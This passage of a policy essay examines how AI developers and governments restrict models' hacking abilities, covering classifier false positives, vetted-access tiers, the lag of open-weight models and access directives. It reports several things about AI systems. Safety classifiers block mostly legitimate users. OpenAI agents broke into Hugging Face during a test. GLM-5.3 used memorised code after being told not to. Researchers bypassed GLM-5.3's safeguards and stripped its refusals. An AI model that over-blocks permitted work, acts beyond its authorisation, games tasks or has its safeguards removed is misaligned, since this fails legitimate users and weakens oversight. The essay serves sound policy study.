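Even an accurate classifier will block mostly legitimate users if attackers are rare. In an invented example, users send 100,000 security requests, of which 100 are malicious. The classifier catches 95% of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 1% of the others, so it flags 95 malicious requests and 999 legitimate ones.

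| | Malicious | Legitimate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 999 | 1,094 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 98,901 | 98,906 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only 95 of the 1,094 flags are correct, or about 9%. The classifier blocks more than ten legitimate requests for every malicious one.

A defender who sends 20 requests a day would, at a 1% error rate, be wrongly blocked once every five working days on average. The problem is worse for an agent, which may take hundreds of steps on a single job. If the classifier checked each step separately and its errors were independent, the agent would have a 63% chance of at least one wrongful block in 100 steps.

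A larger safety margin makes the ratio worse. Suppose the developer adjusts the classifier to catch 99 of the malicious requests, but it then wrongly flags 5% of the rest. The classifier stops four more malicious requests and blocks almost 4,000 more legitimate ones, and fewer than 2% of its flags are correct. That could still be reasonable if each of the four would have led to a disaster, but not if the attacker could get the same help from another model.

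Identity checks change the mix of requests the classifier has to judge. Suppose verified users send 90,000 of the requests, including 20 of the malicious ones, and the developer switches the classifier off for those users. The remaining 10,000 requests include 80 malicious ones. The classifier catches 76 of these and wrongly flags 99 legitimate requests, so about 43% of its flags are now correct.

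Wrongful blocks fall from 999 to 99 even though the classifier is no more accurate. However, 24 malicious requests now get through instead of 5, because nothing stops the 20 from verified accounts. Identity checks help defenders a great deal, but they also make a stolen account or a dishonest employee much more valuable to an attacker.

### Watching accounts over time

Account monitoring can catch some misuse that a check on one conversation would miss, because it covers patterns across many requests. Anthropic used the pace, number and pattern of requests to estimate how much work Claude had done in the 2025 espionage campaign. The same signals can show scale, which can help distinguish an engineer testing a few of her employer's servers from a criminal, who may test thousands belonging to strangers.

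The invented example shows how much a longer record can help. Suppose the 100,000 requests come from 10,000 accounts that send ten each, and ten of those accounts send all the malicious requests. The developer investigates any account with three or more flags. If the classifier's errors are independent, the developer will almost certainly investigate all ten malicious accounts and only about one legitimate account. Around 90% of the investigated accounts would be malicious, compared with 9% of the individually flagged requests.

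In practice, a classifier's errors are correlated. A penetration tester's daily work resembles an attack, so the classifier will flag her repeatedly for the same reason. Monitoring can clear a programmer whose project contained the word "unsafe", but to clear the tester, the model's developer also needs to know who employs her and whether she has permission to test the system.

Monitoring is also slow. An investigator might not close an account until after the attack has succeeded, and the attacker can open another or buy access from an illegal reseller, as some users of ARTEX have done. Monitoring requires the developer to keep records of customers' requests, and security teams may be reluctant to leave descriptions of their own weaknesses on the developer's computers. Anthropic plans to let eligible companies store these records in cloud systems that the companies control.

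### Access for vetted users

Trusted access programs check users' identities and loosen the blocks for those who pass. Anthropic began with Project Glasswing, for the Mythos models, and a separate Cyber Verification Program, which loosened the safeguards on Opus and Sonnet for security teams. Cheng and colleagues explained in May 2026 that verification lets the company block suspicious work more aggressively without cutting off defenders.

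Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced on 6 October that the company was merging the two programmes into one with three levels, all of which include Mythos 5.1. Anthropic tested each level's safeguards by having Claude Opus 5.5 attempt each of the ten attack scenarios in CyScenarioBench five times. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) gives most of the results.

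| Access | Who qualifies | Additional work allowed | Result in 50 attack trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone | None | All blocked at the first prompt |
| Defense | Security teams, open-source maintainers, some individual researchers | Investigating incidents, analysing malware, confirming flaws | 46 blocked at some point, 4 completed |
| Red Team | Organisations only | Authorised penetration tests and simulated attacks | None blocked, 34 completed |
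| Specialized | A few organisations that Anthropic reviews with the US government | Authorised tests of systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | No trials with tier safeguards |

According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026), Opus 5.5 completes 67.6% of these attacks with no safeguards. It completes 68% for Red Team users, so they get essentially its full ability on this test. Anthropic still blocks them from actions such as deploying ransomware.

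These results are good evidence that the developer can give different users very different amounts of hacking help from the same model, but weaker evidence that it can separate attack from defence. Every trial was an attack, so the test didn't measure how often the Defense safeguards block the incident investigations and malware analysis they are supposed to allow. The four completed attacks also show that a user with defensive access can sometimes carry out a whole attack.

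The checks become stricter as access widens. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reports that Defense users must prove their identity. Red Team applicants need proof of their business, controlled credentials and a login method that resists phishing (the theft of passwords through fake messages or websites). These requirements make account theft less likely, which matters more when an account has fewer blocks.

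Verification confirms a user's identity more reliably than their permission to test a particular target. Red Team users may test only systems they have permission to assess, but a network address doesn't show a model whether the system's owner has agreed. The developer has to rely on the user's promise and on records it can examine later.

Small defenders have the most trouble getting access. Anthropic expects to answer Defense applications within days but may take weeks over Red Team ones, and individual researchers can't apply for Red Team access. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy research institute IAPS, raised a similar concern about Glasswing. The original members were mainly large technology companies, and the programme appeared to leave out the big manufacturers of industrial control equipment. Open-source maintainers, whose code many of those companies depend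 on, often lacked the money and time to use such models even if they could get access.

Anthropic (2026) has since tried to reach both groups through a Cyber Mission, launched on 8 October. The program gives operators of critical infrastructure access to Anthropic's models and on-site engineers, and offers open-source projects free, regular scans. Enterprise customers without direct access to Mythos 5.1 can also use Claude Security, which uses the model to scan a company's code and suggest patches for a person to review. A product like this restricts the form of the answer, since the customer asks for a repair and has no open-ended conversation in which to ask for an exploit.

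### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI has moved towards a similar arrangement. It grades dangerous skills under its Preparedness Framework, which ranks Critical above High. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cyber as a precaution when it launched in February 2026, the first time OpenAI had done so for any release. In August the company said it couldn't rule out Critical for GPT-6 Astra, and its *Path to Astra* (2026) placed the model at that level on 1 September.

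OpenAI moved its models up a level after only seven months, but it applied the High label as a precaution, so the two dates don't necessarily show when the models acquired the skills.

OpenAI began to release Astra two days later, so the Critical label changed the terms of public access but didn't prevent it. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, while a small group of testers gets the full capability. OpenAI plans to extend access and offer less restrictive cyber safeguards through its Daybreak programme. Two competing companies have therefore each chosen to release a strong general model and restrict its use for hacking, which suggests that neither saw an acceptable way to sell the coding skill without the hacking skill. Commercial pressure may also have pushed both to release something.

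### Do tight limits help defenders or attackers?

The case against tight limits is that finding flaws and fixing them take the same skill. When a classifier blocks a defender's search, the flaws it would have found stay in the software for someone else to find. Limits may also hinder honest users most. A criminal can switch to a less restricted model or disguise the request, while a small company's only security engineer may give up. This problem is worse if, as in the base-rate example, most of the people a classifier interrupts are doing legitimate work.

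The usual reply is that attackers may benefit first. Defenders have to find a flaw, write a patch and get it installed on every affected machine, while an attacker can learn about the flaw from the patch and needs only one unpatched machine. IAPS cites a survey in which only 15% of organisations running industrial equipment installed patches at least monthly. It also reports that the average time between a flaw being disclosed and its first confirmed exploitation fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 20 hours by April 2026.

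The second comparison may exaggerate the change. If the average groups flaws by the date of disclosure, the recent figure includes only the fast cases, because a flaw disclosed in April 2026 can't yet have taken two years to exploit. The average also leaves out flaws that nobody has exploited. Even so, attackers who can act within hours have a large advantage over organisations that patch every few months.

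Glasswing's results support both sides of this argument. Help Net Security reports that the programme's partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities in their systems between April and July 2026, and that Anthropic found another 5,500 in open-source software by October. More than 33,000 of the total were rated high or critical. Defenders gain a great deal from access to strong models, and organisations outside the programme presumably have many similar flaws that they haven't found.

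But Punto Informatico reports just over 9,300 patches released so far, or about 7% of the flaws. This percentage is rough because the data come mainly from 33 reports by organisations that counted their findings differently. It still suggests that fixing flaws is now a bigger obstacle than finding them. Anthropic concedes that "we haven't yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk".

A large backlog of unrepaired flaws is a reason to restrict exploit development more tightly than flaw discovery. If more people can use a model to find flaws, the backlog will grow, but software owners will also learn what they need to fix. Wider access to exploit development lets more people attack the flaws already in the backlog. Defenders sometimes need exploits to prove that a flaw is real or to test a network, and access for vetted users can meet much of that need.

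These restrictions mainly give defenders more time. In May 2026, Cheng and colleagues expected models as capable as Mythos Preview to become widely available within 6 to 12 months, and IAPS thought that foreign adversaries could reach that level by November. Classifiers and account checks can't restrict someone who runs an open-weight model on their own machines, so defenders may lose their head start when such a model catches up. Whether the delay was worth wrongly blocking legitimate use depends largely on how many known flaws system owners fix before then.

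## Restrictions on who can obtain the model

Classifiers and vetted access limit what people can do with a model that stays on its developer's computers. A blunter measure is to keep people from getting the model at all, which a developer can do by withholding it or a government by forbidding its release. This works only until someone else offers an equally capable model.

The claim that general training is enough to produce hacking skill matters most here because it bears on how soon rivals will catch up. If it is true, a company's lead in hacking will last about as long as its lead in coding. If strong hacking also requires security training, a rival could leave that training out. Rivals that want the skill could still train for it, so the claim matters mainly for whether developers that don't want the skill will catch up too.

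Open-weight models are the best place to test this, because their release ends a restriction for good.

### How far behind open-weight models are

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, was the institute's first public estimate of the lag. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 narrow hacking tasks, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. For each open-weight model, it then looked for an earlier closed model (one whose parameters stay private) with similar results and counted the months between their release dates. It made the same comparison on The Last Ones, its simulated company network.

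| Open-weight model | Narrow tasks | The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Level with Opus 4.6, from 4 months earlier | Level with Opus 4.5, from just under 7 months earlier |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Level with Opus 4.5, from 5 months earlier | Below Sonnet 4.5, from 7 months earlier |

AISI estimates the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. But DeepSeek V4-Pro must lag by more than seven months on long attacks, because it did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which wasn't among the best hacking models of its time.

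If general training produces hacking skill, a developer's models should be about as far behind in hacking as in general ability. In tests by CAISI (2026), GLM-5.2 was about six months behind in general ability and four in hacking. These lags fit that prediction, but Z.ai could also have produced them by training the model on hacking exercises.

Z.ai did that with the next version, GLM-5.3, which it announced in August. The company's launch post called it a model for "frontier coding with emergent cyber capabilities", according to KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*. This sounds like Anthropic's explanation of Mythos Preview. But Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find vulnerabilities, using cyber tasks in controlled environments. GLM-5.3 is therefore good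 evidence of how quickly rivals can catch up, but it does little to show that general training alone is enough to produce these capabilities.

### The joint assessment of Kimi K3

On 23 July 2026 the British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, which covers a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. The table combines figures from that assessment with the American models' average ExploitBench score from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

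| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76.2% |
| ExploitBench flaws used to run arbitrary code | Not given | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| The Last Ones, steps reached out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

The ExploitBench score gives credit for partial progress, so Kimi K3 could score 32% without completing any exploits. It finished The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, while the most reliable closed models finished it in six or seven. These results are close to Opus 4.6's, which averaged 16 steps on the same network and also failed to run code through any of the 41 flaws. Opus 4.6 came out about five months before Kimi K3, so the lag is within AISI's range.

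The institutes also estimated Kimi K3's overall hacking ability on a scale where 400 extra points mean ten times the odds of solving a task, so a model that solves half of a set of tasks would solve about 91% of them after gaining 400 points. The estimate has an unusually wide confidence interval because it rests entirely on ExploitBench. Moonshot's hosting arrangements limited which tests the institutes could run. All 41 of ExploitBench's flaws are in one browser engine, so the estimate would understate the ability of a model that was weak at browser exploits but good at attacking websites. The network test adds some evidence, but one success in ten attempts is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

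The comparison also understates how useful Kimi K3 might be to an attacker. The institutes switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, whereas Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting exploits or attacks. Most attackers can't get the American models without safeguards, so they must choose between Kimi K3 and a stronger model that blocks much of what they want. For exploit writing, they may well prefer Kimi K3. Moonshot has since released Kimi K3's weights, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

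The Decoder suggests that distillation, training one model on the outputs of another, may explain why Kimi K3 is so far behind. This would make sense if Moonshot had trained it on the outputs of closed models that answer coding questions freely but block requests for exploits, because it would then learn coding faster than hacking. A distilled model's hacking skill could therefore lag behind its coding skill for a while, even if the two rise together in the original model.

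### Cheaper models, run many times

Attackers may not need the best model. Johnson (2026), in *AI's 'middle class' has gotten dramatically better at hacking*, describes research from August by the security company XBOW on mid-tier models such as GLM-5.2, xAI's Grok 4.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.7. Six months earlier, such models got lost in moderately complex tasks. Now they mostly complete them. XBOW's head of AI, Albert Ziegler, says that users can run these models for longer because of their low price, and that the models sometimes overtake a frontier model as a result.

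A little arithmetic shows why this change can be abrupt. If a model succeeds with probability p on each attempt and the attempts are independent, then:

chance of at least one success in n attempts = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

On tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $12.50 per task for Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, so the price of one attempt with the first buys about 44 with the second. If the cheap model succeeds once in a thousand attempts, 44 attempts give it only a 4% chance. If it succeeds once in twenty, they give it about a 90% chance. Extra attempts are nearly worthless to a model that almost never succeeds, but they become very valuable once it succeeds occasionally. (Real attempts aren't independent, so these figures are only a rough guide.)

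A test from November partly supports this. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that the security firm A Security compared two open-weight models with five closed ones from Google, xAI and OpenAI. Each had to find 14 flaws planted in newly built web applications. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% in every run, at $0.81 per confirmed flaw. GLM-5.3 found 86% per run, as did the best closed model, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, which cost $9.54 per flaw. The two scores differ by only one flaw, so the ranking means little. The prices leave out part of the cost of a scan, and A Security's own scaffold organised the work. Still, open models evidently match several closed ones at finding ordinary web flaws, and may do it for much less.

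In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, security researcher Saxe argues that a mid-level model criminals can run privately matters more than a stronger one they can't get. The attacks through ARTEX, which mostly used cheap DeepSeek models, support his argument. But while cheap models help attackers exploit neglected systems on a large scale, Mythos-level exploit writing also threatens systems whose owners have installed every available patch.

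### Did Mythos-level models arrive when Anthropic expected?

In May 2026, Cheng and colleagues at Anthropic expected models as capable as Mythos Preview to be widely available within 6 to 12 months, or between November 2026 and May 2027. On 29 September, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), also from Anthropic, said that such models "have now arrived". Its example was GLM-5.3, whose weights Z.ai had planned to release at the end of August, less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

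The strongest evidence for this comes from exploit writing. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 produced 50 full exploits in 410 attempts on ExploitBench, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. On a harder internal Anthropic test of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4% and Mythos on 6%, according to *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* (Ahmed, 2026). Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash both scored zero on the harder test. GLM-5.3 is the only one of these three open models known to have been trained in hacking, and the only one that completed any of the harder tasks, which suggests that security training helped.

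Other evidence is less clear. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of Irregular's 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, whereas GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 in a similar test. Irregular also found that GLM-5.3 reproduced code from memory after testers told it not to. Pogorelec's (2026) *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* reports that memorised code contributed to roughly 80% of the successful discovery runs that Irregular examined. The model may therefore do worse on unpublished flaws. However, Anthropic's researchers used it to find several unknown flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine, which it combined into an exploit that could read files from a visitor's computer.

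Two overall estimates differ on whether GLM-5.3 has caught up with Mythos Preview. The Straits Times reports that CAISI's parent agency put GLM-5.3 about four months behind the leading American systems. GLM-5.3 launched in August, so that lag would put it level with Mythos Preview, which appeared in April. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses Epoch AI's cyber index, and its longer lag puts GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of January or February. Anthropic's model at that time, Opus 4.6, could hardly ever write a browser exploit.

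Anthropic's forecast therefore looks about three months too cautious for exploit writing, if ExploitBench is a fair guide. It is still unclear whether any open model had reached Mythos Preview's level at whole attacks by December. Anthropic has a commercial interest in describing an open competitor as dangerous, but CAISI had already called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking.

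The best closed models have improved in the meantime. On ExploitBench, Mythos 5 wrote more than twice as many exploits as Mythos Preview, and in December AISI described a "rapid advance in cyber capability since April 2026". Attackers can now get close to the capability the best closed models had in April, in at least some kinds of work, but restrictions on the newest models still keep some of the later gains from them.

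### The American directive of June 2026

Governments can also restrict access, and the United States briefly did so in June 2026. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, explain that the Department of Commerce required Anthropic to get a licence before providing Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its two most advanced models at the time, to any foreign person. The rule applied worldwide and included foreign nationals living in the United States.

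Anthropic couldn't quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled the models for everyone. Businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning. Woodward and Rogoyski also cite a law firm's briefing, according to whose title the department authorised release to specific trusted partners. Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 in July, after adding its stricter classifier.

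The directive distinguished users by nationality, which is a poor indicator of their intentions. If Anthropic had been able to apply it exactly, an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5 while a hospital in an allied country lost access. In practice, the directive kept the model from both attackers and defenders.

The suspension also gave foreign customers a reason to consider other models. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, a few days after the directive, and South China Morning Post's *How Anthropic's Fable 5 shutdown could help China's Zhipu GLM-5.2 gain ground* described the suspension as an opportunity for Chinese companies. GLM-5.2 was the weaker model, but CAISI found that its safeguards allowed it to help with exploit development. Some of the customers who switched would have moved from a model with strict safeguards to one with almost none.

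Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that countries without a leading developer should negotiate guaranteed access and keep open-weight models as a fallback. RUSI's *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery Is Reshaping National Cyber Defence* similarly recommends that Britain use the best foreign tools but rely on its own or open-source systems for sensitive work. If many governments follow this advice, they will want strong open models to remain available, which will make a general restriction harder to agree on.

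### What should trigger a restriction?

A regulator that wants to restrict dangerous models must decide which models qualify. It can set a maximum score on hacking tests, or it can use a general measure, such as a broad capability score or the amount of computation used in training. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) favours the first approach, arguing that regulators should control specific high-risk capabilities rather than whole models. This approach is appealing because a harmless model could go unregulated however capable it was in other ways.

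If coding and hacking ability rise together, a rule that restricts models above a hacking limit won't stay narrow. Every leading coding model will eventually cross the limit, so the regulator would end up restricting all the most useful general models without having planned to.

Hacking tests also go out of date quickly. David Slater, a co-founder of the security firm Armadin, said his agents had beaten every public hacking benchmark within four weeks (Constantin, 2026, *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests*). US agencies had until 1 August 2026 to set up a classified testing process, which should at least keep the answers out of training data. A test with too small a token budget can also miss a dangerous model, as GPT-6.2 Astra's long runs on Zero Energy suggest. And a developer can run hacking tests only once it has a model to test, which may already be dangerous by then. OpenAI's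 agents broke into Hugging Face during such a test.

Training computation avoids this last problem because a developer can estimate it in advance, but it is a poor guide to hacking skill. Distillation can give a model skills that would otherwise take much more computation, and a few hacking exercises late in training could raise hacking skill a lot while adding little to the total. Training computation also leaves out the tokens a model uses after release.

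A general capability score would catch some of these cases, but it fails when a model hacks better than its general ability suggests. If a regulator had restricted every model at or above the level of Opus 4.6, then on CAISI's figures a general score would have missed GLM-5.2, which a hacking test would have caught. Mythos Preview is a more serious example, because it seems to have been further ahead of the trend in hacking than in general ability.

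Regulators could use a general score or a computation estimate to decide which models need thorough hacking tests before release, then use the test results to set the restrictions. This wouldn't cover a small model with a lot of security training unless its developer also had to report that training. For open-weight models, regulators have to decide on restrictions before release. Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks to strengthen its safeguards, but Fasano and colleagues could still bypass them 64% to 100% of the time with simple techniques. Kumari reports that they also altered the model so that it refused less and kept most of its normal abilities. Removing the refusals was evidently much easier than removing the hacking skill would be.

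### What a few months' delay is worth

A delay reduces harm if owners fix their systems before attackers get a comparable model. Between April and October 2026, developers patched about 1,550 flaws a month from those found by Glasswing's partners and Anthropic. At that rate, even if every patch went to a serious flaw, developers would fix only 19% to 33% of the 33,000 serious flaws during a lead of 4 to 7 months. Fixing all of them would take about 21 months.

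This estimate is rough because the counts behind it are rough, and the pace may improve as organisations get used to the work. It is also optimistic in one respect, since a released patch protects only those who install it, and few industrial operators install patches monthly.

How much a delay helps depends on how fast owners fix their vulnerable systems. The table assumes they fix a constant share of those remaining each month.

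| Share fixed each month | Still vulnerable after 4 months | Still vulnerable after 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 81% | 70% |
| 20% | 41% | 21% |
| 50% | 6% | 1% |

The three extra months help most in the middle row, where they protect another 20% of all systems. Fast owners have nearly finished after four months, and slow ones are still mostly exposed after seven. A government that wants more benefit from a fixed delay should therefore help slow owners speed up, for example by paying for maintainers' time.

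Delaying access to a stronger model does much less to protect people who haven't patched flaws that are already public. Chmura (2026), in *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*, expected attackers to exploit more known but unpatched flaws in the months after Mythos Preview's announcement, and cheap open models can now help them do this. In one of Anthropic's tests, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash combined a recently disclosed Chrome flaw with another known one to build a working exploit. According to Kumari, this took eight hours of model work, 20 minutes of human attention and $20.40.

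A delay is more useful against flaws that nobody has published. RUSI cites RAND research which found that exploits for such flaws stayed useful for an average of 6.9 years after someone privately discovered them. Attackers who got a Mythos-level model first could therefore have built up a stock of exploits that worked for years. If defenders have the model first, they can fix some of those flaws before attackers find them. Those fixes remain after the defenders' lead ends, so a temporary restriction can have a lasting benefit.

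The lead also continues as long as closed models keep improving. When an open model catches up with the best closed model from April, defenders with access to the best one from December can already look for flaws that the open model would miss. This protects them only if they can find a flaw, patch it and install the patch within the 4 to 7 months before attackers get the same ability. That is easy with a browser that updates automatically, but not possible at a power station that shuts down for maintenance once a year.

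Restricting access gives defenders a lead only if they have the model while attackers don't. Glasswing met that condition for its members, but the June directive didn't, because it led Anthropic to switch the models off for everyone. Such a suspension can still give a developer time to repair its safeguards, but it uses up part of the lead, because competitors keep training their own models while defenders have to stop searching for vulnerabilities.
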